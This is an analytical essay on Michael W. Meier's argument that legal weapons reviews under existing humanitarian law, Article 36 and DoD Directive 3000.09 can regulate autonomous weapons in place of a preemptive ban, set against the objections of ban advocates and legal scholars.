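# Michael W. Meier on legal weapons reviews as an alternative to banning autonomous weapons

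## Who Michael Meier is and what the dispute is about

Michael W. Meier is an American specialist in the law of war who led the United States delegation to the first international meetings on lethal autonomous weapons and later reviewed new weapons for the US Army. He argues that the existing law of war can govern autonomous weapons, provided governments examine each new weapon carefully before they field it. Human rights organisations and many states instead want a treaty banning the weapons before they come into general use.

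The existing law is international humanitarian law (IHL), which American military lawyers usually call the law of armed conflict or the law of war. The argument relies mainly on two of its rules. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct their fire at military objectives and not at civilians. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. To secure compliance, Meier relies on the legal review, in which a government lawyer examines whether a new weapon is lawful. He would add policy, technical and operational checks, and he calls the whole process a comprehensive weapons review.

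Speaking for the US government in Geneva, Meier (2015), in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, called it "premature" to determine where the talks should lead, a much weaker claim than that a ban is unnecessary. By September 2016 he worked for the Army, and at a round table in Sanremo that month he observed that IHL does not specifically prohibit or restrict autonomy in weapons, according to the proceedings, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Weapons and international rule of law* (2022). He also conceded that current technology might not meet the law's requirements in some offensive uses, and that cities are "significantly harder" than an empty desert.

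### From Army lawyer to weapons reviewer

Meier served as an Army judge advocate, a uniformed lawyer, from 1986 until he retired as a colonel in 2009. He then spent seven years as a lawyer at the State Department, according to his contributor page at Just Security, an online law and security journal. His work there included arms transfers and the law governing US military operations, and he headed the delegation on autonomous weapons, according to his profile on Articles of War, West Point's law-of-war site.

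In 2016 he returned to the Army as the senior civilian adviser on the law of war to the Judge Advocate General, the Army's top lawyer, and stayed until 2023. In an April 2026 Just Security essay, *“Precision Strike Missiles” (PrSMs) in Iran War*, he writes that he was responsible for the Army's legal reviews of new weapons, a task he had earlier described to diplomats. Since 2023 he has taught, first at Emory University and then at Georgetown, and worked as a consultant. The Articles of War profile lists OpenAI and the Institute for Defense Analysis among his clients.

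Few people in the debate have reviewed weapons for a living, so Meier's account of how reviews work deserves weight, but he is also defending a system he helped to run. He was a government official until 2023, so in much of the public record, including the Geneva statements, he speaks for the United States. He also published under his own name in those years, with an article on comprehensive weapons reviews in the *Temple International & Comparative Law Journal* (volume 30, number 1, 2016) and a book chapter in 2018. He wrote the 2026 essay after leaving office.

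### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Lethal autonomous weapons systems, which diplomats call LAWS, have no agreed definition, though the core idea is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Ettinger (2021) points out that people disagree even about what sort of definition they want. Some use LAWS for all systems with autonomous functions, a few of which may raise legal problems, while others reserve the term for the problematic ones. Anyone who adopts the narrower usage has partly decided that LAWS are objectionable before the argument starts.

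Three weapons already in service show why the boundary is hard to draw. A remotely piloted drone may fly thousands of miles from its pilot, but the pilot decides when to fire, and few people would call that autonomous. A homing torpedo is less clear. The crew chooses to launch it, and its own sensors then steer it to a ship. Aegis, the air-defence system on US Navy warships, is even less clear. It can track and engage incoming missiles faster than a crew could choose each shot, so the sailors may only supervise, ready to step in, a role engineers describe as "on the loop".

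All three fall outside the category in the American view, which Meier set out in Geneva in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016). He argued that the talks had a mandate to discuss "emerging technologies" and that these weapons already existed. He acknowledged that opinions varied widely. Some delegates seemed to have in mind machines that teach themselves, while others defined LAWS broadly enough to include fairly rudimentary computer-aided weapons. His government thought the talks did not yet need a definition.

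Sorting weapons by date has an obvious weakness. If the worry is about machines attacking targets that no person has individually chosen, it applies to any system that does this, whether it entered service last year or in the 1980s. Five months later in Sanremo, Meier cited Aegis as an example of militaries using autonomy with some success, and said that homing munitions can strike more discriminately and with less risk to civilians. This was consistent with his position, since a weapon can have autonomous functions without being one of the LAWS under discussion. But that distinction means that the good record of a ship's defences against missiles over open sea is only indirect evidence about a weapon that searches for people or vehicles in a town.

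Governments have since come a little closer to agreement. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the expert group in Geneva finished three years of work in September 2026 with a report that includes a characterization of LAWS. The expert report does not bind anyone, and a treaty would still need its own definition.

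### What Article 36 requires

The treaty basis for weapons reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state.

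In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors respect for IHL, reads the article broadly, as covering weapons of every type and the tactics and operating procedures for using them. A weapon bought off the shelf needs a review, and the buyer cannot simply rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another country. An old weapon also needs one if someone modifies it in a way that alters its function. A software update that changed how a weapon picks its targets would presumably require a review for this reason. But the reviewer has to consider only the weapon's normal or expected use, since almost any weapon can be misused.

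The article prescribes no procedure for doing this. The ICRC argues that each party must at least have a formal one, and that other parties may ask to be informed about it, but no party has to publish its reviewers' conclusions or share them with other governments.

States therefore review weapons in different ways. In the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) collected the procedures of nine countries and noted that very few states are known to have a formal review mechanism. Belgium has a commission with six permanent members, one of them a military doctor. The chief of defence usually follows its advice but is not bound by it. Germany has had a permanent steering group since 2015, and its assessments stand unless someone overrules them. In the Netherlands, the defence minister makes the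 final decision, which binds the armed forces. Dutch reviewers have attached conditions or restrictions to all but a very few of the weapons they approved, which supports Meier's case because it suggests that a review can do more than simply approve a weapon.

No outside body checks whether a state has held a review or reached the right answer. Cochrane (2020), in *Conducting Article 36 Legal Reviews for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, cites Boulanin's observation that the reviews are national procedures beyond international oversight, with no established standards. In a law journal article almost half a century after the Protocol, Buchan (2026) still found it unsettled who must carry out a review, what they must examine, when, and against which legal standards.

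The United States is not a party to the Protocol, as Meier said in Sanremo, but he added that it had reviewed its weapons since 1974, before the Protocol existed. The U.S. Department of Defense describes these reviews as its own policy. "Article 36 review" is therefore a common but loose name for the American practice, and Boulanin and Verbruggen include the United States in their compendium. Whether states outside the Protocol have a legal duty to review weapons is disputed. In substance, the American review looks similar to one under Article 36. The lawyer considers whether a specific rule forbids the weapon, whether its use would cause unnecessary suffering and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. Some autonomous weapons need extra approvals under Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

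Reviews are kept secret even from insiders who have left. Meier wrote in 2026 that the rules required a review of a new Army missile before its use in combat, but that he could not tell whether one had taken place. In his Just Security essay, he added that he knew from experience of weapons that had reached the field without one.

### The weapon and the attack

Reviews belong mainly to weapons law, the rules that determine whether a weapon is lawful at all. Targeting law determines whether a particular attack is lawful. A reviewer would very likely approve an accurate missile with an ordinary explosive warhead. If a commander then aims it at a school that no soldiers are using, the attack is unlawful, but the missile is still a lawful weapon. Using poison, by contrast, is unlawful whatever the target.

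In a 2026 essay, Meier discussed press reports that linked the Army's new Precision Strike Missile to a strike on a sports hall and a school in southern Iran, an accusation US Central Command denied. Based on public information, he saw no reason to think the missile itself was unlawful, but he wrote that deliberately directing it at the two buildings would violate the rule of distinction if they were civilian objects.

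Meier divides responsibility in the same way. He told the Sanremo meeting that a reviewer need not foresee every misuse, and that the commander on the scene applies the law of targeting when the weapon is used. The two roles overlap somewhat even for ordinary weapons. The ICRC insists that a reviewer must consider how forces expect to use a weapon, and should attach conditions where, for example, the blast is too wide for populated areas. Meier said American reviewers recommend such restrictions too.

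Autonomy makes this division harder to maintain. A person firing a guided missile picks the target and has some idea of what is around it. If a weapon picks its own targets hours after launch, the commander decides only whether to release it, and part of the targeting judgement is made earlier, during the design and testing stages where the reviewer works. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision, raised a similar concern at the same meeting. According to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's proceedings, he agreed with Meier that some autonomous functions have helped commanders apply force more predictably. But he worried that as weapons roam over wider areas for longer periods, a commander's legal judgement about "an attack" could cover so much that it would mean very little.

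### The demand for a ban and the forum for it

Supporters of a preemptive ban want a treaty that forbids states to develop, produce or use fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, gives the fullest version of their reasons. Telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is trying to surrender, often means reading a person's intentions from tone of voice or posture, and the organisation doubts that programmers can ever build this ability into a machine. It also argues that weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires human judgement about circumstances nobody foresaw when designing the weapon. When such a weapon kills unlawfully, there may be no one to punish, because the machine has no criminal intent and its commander may have neither ordered the killing nor been able to predict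 it. Many people also find it morally intolerable for a machine to decide who dies. Human Rights Watch responds to proposals to confine the weapons to deserts or the deep sea by saying that defenders of cluster munitions once made similar promises, and that armies went on to use those munitions in populated areas. Supporters therefore consider it urgent to act before the weapons enter arsenals.

Supporters of a ban also see value in reviews. On the day Meier gave his 2015 statement, Human Rights Watch (2015) told the same meeting that serious weapons reviews were desirable but "clearly not nearly enough". Some advocates of a treaty would make reviews part of it. In *Evaluating ‘meaningful human control’ in weapon review processes*, written for Moyes's group, Minor (2017) proposed new international law to guarantee "meaningful human control" over the use of force, with national reviews as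 one way of carrying it out. The United States has preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that also covers design, training and deployment. The disagreement is therefore about whether reviews under existing law are sufficient, since hardly anyone disputes that they are worth doing.

Governments have mostly argued about this within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which its parties can add protocols on particular weapons. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, and ban supporters asked for a sixth. The parties first met on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in May 2014, with 87 countries attending, according to the *Report on Activities* (2014) by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition. They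 held two more informal meetings before setting up a formal group of experts.

CCW parties decide by consensus, so a few unwilling governments can slow the talks. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch reported, 76 states favoured opening negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. The Stop Killer Robots campaign published a higher count in November, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The review conference that month nonetheless ended without agreement to negotiate a protocol. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that the experts will continue drafting until 2028, and that the parties left it to them to recommend whether the text should be legally binding.

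## How a US weapons review works, by Meier's account

Meier described the ordinary legal review most fully in his April 2026 essay for Just Security, where he works through every question a reviewer has to answer about one weapon, the Army's Precision Strike Missile. Lockheed Martin developed the missile, which can reach at least 499 kilometres, to replace an older one with a maximum range of 300. The essay never mentions autonomy, but autonomous weapons have to pass the same basic legal review, along with further checks.

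He was responding to the disputed strike on a sports hall and a school in the city of Lamerd, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Local officials cited in Iranian media said this strike and others nearby had killed at least 21 people. In its denial, US Central Command said video of the attack showed a weapon resembling an Iranian cruise missile. Meier notes that the command offered little evidence for this. His legal analysis of the missile does not depend on which account is correct.

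### What the reviewer receives, and when

The procedure comes from Army Regulation 27-53, the U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), which also covers weapons that the Army buys off the shelf or rushes into service. The agency or command that wants the weapon sends a written request to the responsible legal adviser. According to Meier, the request must include at least a general description of the weapon, its intended use and its "reasonably anticipated effects", along with all the tests, computer models and laboratory studies that help establish those effects. The reviewer can ask for more, but still works mostly from evidence that the weapon's sponsors have gathered, and the quality of that evidence limits the quality of the review.

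American weapons programmes pass through decision points called milestones. A programme enters formal development at Milestone B and production at Milestone C. As Meier summarises the regulation, a legal review should take place early, around Milestone B, and a final one must be complete before the Army awards the first production contract, generally at Milestone C. The missile passed Milestone C on 2 July 2025, about eight months before Central Command announced its first use in combat. Meier presumes it received its legal review around the time it passed Milestone C, but he cannot confirm this.

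### The three questions

The reviewer first checks whether the law specifically prohibits the weapon's class. Meier's list of prohibited weapons, taken from the Defense Department's law-of-war manual, includes poison, chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and certain mines and booby-traps. A second list covers lawful weapons that are subject to legal or policy restrictions, including cluster munitions, incendiary weapons and riot control agents. Autonomy is on neither list. The missile passes this check because it carries a single warhead and not the bomblets, or submunitions, that would make it a cluster munition. Meier cites reports that a later version may release bomblets, and a reviewer would have to repeat the check for that version.

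The result of a review also depends on which treaties a country has accepted, as Meier explained in his 2016 Sanremo remarks, published in De Vidts and Beruto's proceedings, *Weapons and the International Rule of Law*. American reviewers apply the Environmental Modification Convention, which restricts manipulating the environment as a weapon, because the United States is a party. They do not apply the rules on environmental damage in Additional Protocol I, which the United States does not accept. A reviewer in a country that has joined the Protocol could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same weapon.

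If no specific rule prohibits the weapon, the reviewer considers whether its intended use is "calculated to cause" superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, terms that Meier treats as generally synonymous. A weapon may lawfully inflict terrible wounds on soldiers. It fails the test only if, in normal use, it has a particular effect and governments consider the resulting injury manifestly disproportionate to the military necessity for it. This wording closely follows a 1990s guide by W. Hays Parks, the lawyer who set up the department's review system.

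To apply the test, the reviewer establishes why the military needs the weapon, examines what it is designed to do and how forces intend to use it, and compares its effects with those of similar lawful weapons already in use. In Sanremo, Meier gave the example of ammunition for a new handgun. The developers might argue that they need a bullet more likely to incapacitate the person it hits. Testers would measure such things as its speed on impact, how far it penetrates the body and how much tissue it disrupts, and the reviewer would weigh the injury against the need. Meier conceded that this involves "a little bit of balance".

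The Precision Strike Missile explodes just above its target and blasts tungsten pellets outwards. Meier sees no reason why it should fail a review, because the United States already has similar weapons and the longer range meets a military need, though he would want the reviewer to check the wound data. Comparing new weapons with existing ones means that a weapon that wounds people much as the old ones do is likely to pass, however bad the wounds are. Richard Moyes, the campaigner who spoke alongside Meier in Sanremo, complained that weighing wounds against military necessity makes it harder to rule that any pattern of wounding is always unacceptable.

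The last question is whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, which depends on whether it is "capable of being directed" against a military objective. Meier explains that this standard does not require terminal guidance, meaning guidance all the way to the point of impact, or the most precise weapon in every case. It does rule out "blind weapons", which no one can direct at a military objective with any reasonable assurance, and weapons with essentially random effects, which would be about as likely to hit civilians as combatants.

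Early reports and testing put the missile's circular error probable at less than one metre, so about half the missiles should land within a metre of the aim point. The missile easily passes the legal test on that figure. But Meier could not establish how far the pellets spread, and he writes that if they spread far, the reviewer might recommend against using the missile in populated areas. Such a recommendation matters because the legal test rules out so few weapons. Moyes pointed out in Sanremo that there is "a very large grey area" between a weapon that no one can aim and a highly accurate one.

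Meier concludes that the missile is lawful if the test data confirm the public information. The New York Times gave three possible explanations for the damage in Lamerd: an intentional strike, a design flaw or manufacturing defect, and improper target selection. Only a flaw or defect would be a problem with the weapon itself. In that case, Meier writes, the military should withdraw the missile from operational use until engineers have fixed and retested it. He also said in Sanremo that reviewers must reassess an existing weapon whenever a modification changes its function.

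### What Directive 3000.09 adds for autonomous weapons

Autonomy makes little difference to the question about suffering, since a warhead causes the same wounds whether a person or a computer chose the target. But it matters a great deal to whether a weapon can be directed at a military objective. If software picks the target, the answer depends on how reliably the software recognises military objectives, which a circular error probable of one metre doesn't show. Just after describing the extra reviews that the Defense Department requires under Directive 3000.09, Meier told the Sanremo meeting that the need for a weapon to be "sufficiently predictable and reliable" takes on particular significance with LAWS.

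The latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), bases its definition of an autonomous weapon on the same core idea as the Geneva talks and expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and could stop. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. So a missile that homes in on a formation its crew has selected is semi-autonomous, while a drone that circles over a valley and attacks any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

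The Army would need senior approval for such a drone twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must agree before fielding.

At the development stage these officials are mostly judging a design and a set of plans. They must verify that:

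- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force;
- the drone would complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and would otherwise break off or ask the operator for further input;
- the design and the planned way of using it take account of risks to anyone or anything that is not a target;
- safety features and protection against tampering and hacking keep failures to a minimum;
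- there are plans to test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the phrase about human judgment requires people to be involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require them to control it manually. An officer who studies the valley, concludes that only enemy tanks are there and launches the drone could satisfy the standard without choosing any individual tank.

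At the fielding stage, the officials check that testers have assessed how reliably the drone performs in realistic conditions and shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. Operators must have training that explains what the drone can and cannot do, and controls they can readily understand. A monitoring system must be in place to detect changes in the drone's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. Lawyers must also have completed a full legal review. The Directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no figure for what is acceptable.

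Meier said that under the Directive such weapons "get two legal reviews instead of one", though by his 2026 account Army lawyers should look at ordinary weapons early too. The difference is that the Directive makes the early review a condition of approval, so a programme cannot properly enter development without it.

Many weapons with autonomous functions do not need the senior reviews. The Directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects such as incoming missiles, not at people. Aegis, in its usual role of protecting warships, appears to fit that exemption. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

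When Meier described the two senior reviews in 2016, the department had apparently never used them. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the Directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The trade publication Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. In August 2023, an official told DefenseScoop that the department had since started the process, but said the details were classified.

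### The 2023 revision and the rewrite ordered in 2026

The 2023 revision kept the two senior reviews, the two legal reviews and the standard of appropriate human judgment that Meier described in Sanremo. It also set up a working group to advise the senior officials, and it requires weapons that use AI to comply with ethical principles the department adopted in 2020. An approved weapon needs another senior review if a change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment takes it outside what officials approved.

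The Directive was not revised in 2025, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the January 2023 version as the most recent. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the department to update the Directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this puts the Directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and AI systems that people can control.

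A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about a hurried rewrite. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked how the department would prevent them if it shortened testing or limited human judgment.

The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The 90 days ran out in early September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to the rules, though it may soon be replaced. The defense secretary must notify Congress's defense committees of any change within 30 days, and a more recent law also requires the department to notify Congress of waivers.

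Even a drastic rewrite of the directive need not affect the ordinary legal review, which rests on other directives and on regulations such as the Army's. The senior approvals and the compulsory early legal review are more vulnerable to a rewrite. They are a large part of what distinguishes the American process for autonomous weapons from a lawyer's opinion on a finished product.

### Why the review has to be comprehensive

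Meier used the phrase "comprehensive weapons review" in the title of his 2016 article in the Temple International & Comparative Law Journal. In Sanremo that September, he called the American process "holistic" and described its non-legal parts. A weapon goes through five acquisition phases, from the military's statement of what it needs, through technical analysis, engineering and production, to support in service. Engineers consider safety in every phase, and boards of experts also examine weapons with safety-critical functions against industry and government standards.

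One reason for involving so many people is cost. Asked whether a review had ever caused anyone to modify or abandon a weapon, Meier named no example. He replied that reviewers would be doing everyone a disservice if they found a weapon unlawful after the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, so the specialists try to resolve problems long before that. Blaise Cathcart, a Canadian major general on the same panel, said Canada's lawyers similarly tell developers what a weapon needs to meet the legal standard. This is a sensible way to develop weapons, but it makes a lack of rejected weapons poor evidence of whether reviews work, since it could reflect good early advice or undemanding reviewers.

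The other reason is that the lawyer cannot answer the legal questions without the engineers. This is hardly a problem with a rifle, because testers know how to establish what a bullet does. When Meier spoke, engineers were still working out how to test autonomous weapons properly. He said they would have to show that a weapon was reliable and predictable before a lawyer could review it.

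## Can reviews do the work of a ban? The argument and the objections

Meier has made his case for weapons reviews in pieces, through official statements, answers to questions and short articles. Put together, the pieces amount to roughly this argument, though the numbering and wording are a reconstruction and not his own:

1. International humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and it does not forbid autonomy as such.
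2. Testing can show, before a weapon reaches the field, whether it is predictable enough to use lawfully.
3. Governments review their weapons in good faith.
4. Limits on use and the commander's judgement take care of the remaining risks.
5. A ban is therefore unnecessary.

Few lawyers dispute that the law applies. The argument's premises about testing and good faith are much weaker, and its conclusion doesn't quite follow even if all the premises are true.

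### The law already covers autonomous weapons

Speaking as an Army official in Sanremo in 2016, Meier gave the example of the homing munition, which can reduce the risk to civilians. According to De Vidts and Beruto's record of the meeting, he added that better weapon performance serves both military and humanitarian interests. If he is right, a rule against autonomy as such would prohibit some weapons that spare civilians.

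Human Rights Watch doubts that the weapons could comply with the law, and it also invokes the Martens Clause, an old provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. The US delegation, which Meier then headed, told the Geneva talks in April 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon, much less one that does not yet exist. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites that statement and largely agrees. He thinks the clause helps lawyers interpret other rules and is not a separate test for weapons, although he notes that treating it as a separate test would severely constrain weapons that target people autonomously.

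A more practical difficulty is that the law does not specify how much control people must keep over a weapon. The campaign group Article 36 argued in an April 2016 briefing that without a rule on this, reviewers in different countries have no shared basis for their decisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross reasoned that because the rules on attacks are addressed to human beings, a weapon beyond human control would be unlawful by its nature, and a review would reveal this (ICRC 2019). But hardly anyone proposes to build such a weapon. Reviewers are more likely to face a drone that an officer launches over a chosen area for two hours, and two honest reviewers could easily disagree about whether it is lawful. So existing law does cover autonomous weapons, but it leaves much of the dispute unresolved.

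### Testing can show whether a weapon is predictable

At Sanremo, someone asked how a reviewer can assess a weapon when nobody knows what is going to happen. Meier called this "a valid concern and a struggle". He said testers fire a rifle a certain number of times, but with a computer-controlled weapon, "do you do 10 thousand or 10 million tests?" He left that decision to the engineers.

If a weapon picks a wrong target with some unknown probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops below 5% if *p* is larger than about 3/*n*, so testers who see no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Ten thousand tests without a failure put the limit at about 1 in 3,300, and ten million at about 1 in 3.3 million. A single failure in the ten thousand would raise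 the limit to about 1 in 2,100.

This matters more when a weapon makes many decisions. If an army launches 500 drones and each one examines 200 objects, the drones make 100,000 decisions. After ten thousand tests without a failure, the army still could not rule out a failure rate that would produce 30 mistakes on average across those decisions. After ten million such tests, that figure would fall to 0.03.

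These limits apply only to the conditions tested. If 100 of the ten thousand trials took place in heavy rain, the testers can conclude only that the failure rate in heavy rain is below about 3%. Simulation makes ten million runs practical, but if the simulator misrepresents how a street looks through smoke, every run repeats the same error and the trials are not independent.

An enemy will also look for conditions that nobody tested. Two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe a scenario from a May 2025 symposium in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the weapon does not attack them because its sensors no longer recognise them as military objectives. Buchan gives a worse example, in which someone alters a school bus's appearance so that the software identifies it as a military transport.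 He adds that developers often cannot explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement".

Testers also have no known right answers against which to judge a weapon's decisions about proportionality. They can check whether it told a tank from a bus because they know which it was. But the legal standard for proportionality, as Human Rights Watch points out, is what a reasonable military commander would have done, and this varies with the circumstances. Ten million trials can't establish whether destroying a particular tank justifies the expected deaths of four people beside it unless someone has already decided the correct answer.

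Cathcart, the Canadian general on Meier's panel, gave the best reply to all this. He said the law requires only a balance of probability that the weapon will behave as its designers intended, not certainty. Armies already give deadly weapons to very young men and women whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and they manage the risk through training. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection, but a thousand drones running the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas soldiers tend to make different ones.

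Even excellent test results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. McKee and Colclough say that forces may have to update their weapons within hours of meeting a new deception. Under Army policy, if soldiers substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, its legal opinion is no longer valid and a central office must review the weapon again. The two lawyers call that office a "single point of failure" that cannot keep pace. They suggest letting lawyers in the field conduct preliminary reviews, delegating some decisions to regional commands, and defining more strictly which modifications count as substantial.

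Meier's rule was that a modification needs a new review if it changes the weapon's function. Buchan similarly asks whether a change is material. A lighter drone that uses less fuel does not need another review, but defensive software does if programmers have altered it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks. Retraining a weapon to see through tyres falls between these cases. The weapon's official function stays the same, but its targeting decisions may change, and the earlier trials did not test the new software. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service lives. Buchan thinks Article 36 does not require this, but warns that a system that keeps learning in the field may start behaving in ways no earlier test revealed.

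So testing can support a claim about a particular version of a weapon in particular conditions. This is useful, but it isn't enough to establish the premise if the weapon will face a clever enemy and receive weekly updates.

### Governments review their weapons in good faith

In December 2022, while still the Army's law-of-war adviser, Meier estimated in his Lieber Institute article, *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons*, that about 20 states conduct reviews. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20, and Article 36 put the number below 30 in 2016. More than 170 states are party to the Protocol that requires reviews. The counts include only states that outsiders know conduct reviews, so the true number could be higher, but even Cathcart, who strongly supports reviews, said the record was "not a good story".

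A defender of reviews could reply that review offices matter mainly in the countries likely to build advanced weapons. The group Article 36 lists six states that had outlined their procedures in the Geneva talks: Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. But the group also says that nobody knows whether every state interested in autonomous weapons conducts reviews, and states that buy weapons need reviews as well as those that build them. A small country may also want to review weapons but lack the means. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, warns that testing autonomous weapons takes considerable money and technical skill, and that some states will be less able than others to do it.

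The United States has conducted reviews for decades, but it does not consider itself legally required to. A state outside the Protocol would have that duty only under customary law. A practice becomes customary law when it is widespread and states follow it because they believe the law requires it. In his 2026 Just Security essay, Meier reports the Pentagon's position that there is too little evidence of either the practice or the belief.

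Buchan explains why the Pentagon's position is hard to refute. So many states have joined the Protocol that few remain outside it to show what states do without a treaty obligation. Of those few, only Israel and the United States are known to review their weapons, and neither accepts that customary law requires it to. Many states that have joined the Protocol seem to ignore its review requirement. Buchan finds a better basis for a duty to review weapons in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. In his view, a state cannot do this without checking its weapons before fielding them. This duty would bind the United States too, but it is narrower than Article 36, which also applies while a weapon is still being studied or developed.

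If the Pentagon is right, a future administration could abandon reviews without breaking international law, although using an unlawful weapon would still be illegal. This is a serious weakness in a policy that is supposed to make a treaty unnecessary.

Secrecy makes it hard to check whether governments review weapons in good faith. Meier defends it by saying that reviews contain companies' proprietary information and technical details that need protection. Moyes, the campaigner from Article 36, accepted in Sanremo that governments have reasons for secrecy, but argued that secret reviews cannot build common international standards. A reviewer in one country may approve a weapon that a reviewer elsewhere would reject, and neither would know about the difference.

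The most damaging evidence is Meier's admission that some weapons reached the field unreviewed. He writes in Just Security that the practice in such cases was to conduct a review as soon as the reviewer found out. He does not say how many cases there were or which weapons they involved. He also writes that the process "has worked very well up until now". Both statements could be true if the lapses were rare and the weapons were ordinary. But the admission shows that even in a country with one of the oldest review systems in the world, the safeguard depends on someone telling the lawyers that a weapon exists.

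Whether reviews can do the work of a ban also depends on the lawyers' independence. The Army's Judge Advocate General reviews all the weapons the Army acquires, according to a reply that the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) sent to a Stockholm research institute. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. There is no sign that weapons reviews were the reason, but a reviewer who fears dismissal may find it harder to refuse a weapon that the secretary wants. Meier does not make this point.

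In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected the AI company Anthropic's refusal to let it use Anthropic's products for fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls this a clear sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since a dispute with a supplier reveals little about how Army lawyers do their work. But the dispute does show why other governments may not want to take American reviews on trust.

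Meier expects good faith mostly because of incentives. He told the Sanremo meeting that the government owes its commanders confidence that their weapons are legal. Commanders also want weapons that hit what they aim at. A ban would need good faith too, because an inspector could not easily tell from the outside whether a drone's software waits for a human decision. But a treaty would give other states a public rule to cite. The group Article 36 suggests borrowing from the regulation of drugs, pesticides and nuclear power, where independent bodies enforce compliance and new evidence of harm can reopen a decision. These reforms would strengthen reviews without a ban, but governments would have to give up some of the secrecy Meier defends.

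### Limits on use and the commander's judgement handle the rest

Armies already restrict how equipment may be used. Cathcart described a powerful loudspeaker that Canadian forces could use to hail distant ships but not as a weapon, because it can burst eardrums at close range. Buchan applies the same idea to an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun. Suppose tests show that the vehicle distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in a storm. The reviewer can turn those findings into a checklist for the commander to compare with the conditions of the day. If no set of restrictions is good enough, the reviewer can refuse approval.

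This works in Meier's desert example because of the restrictions. If there really are no civilians in the area, the weapon doesn't have to recognise them or weigh their lives against a military advantage. In a city it may have to do both, and people come and go after the commander has launched it. Human Rights Watch argues that whether an attack is proportionate depends on conditions at the moment of the strike, and that a commander who releases an autonomous weapon must rely on the manufacturer's predictions about how it will behave then. On this view, the weapon does part of the targeting that Meier assigns to the commander.

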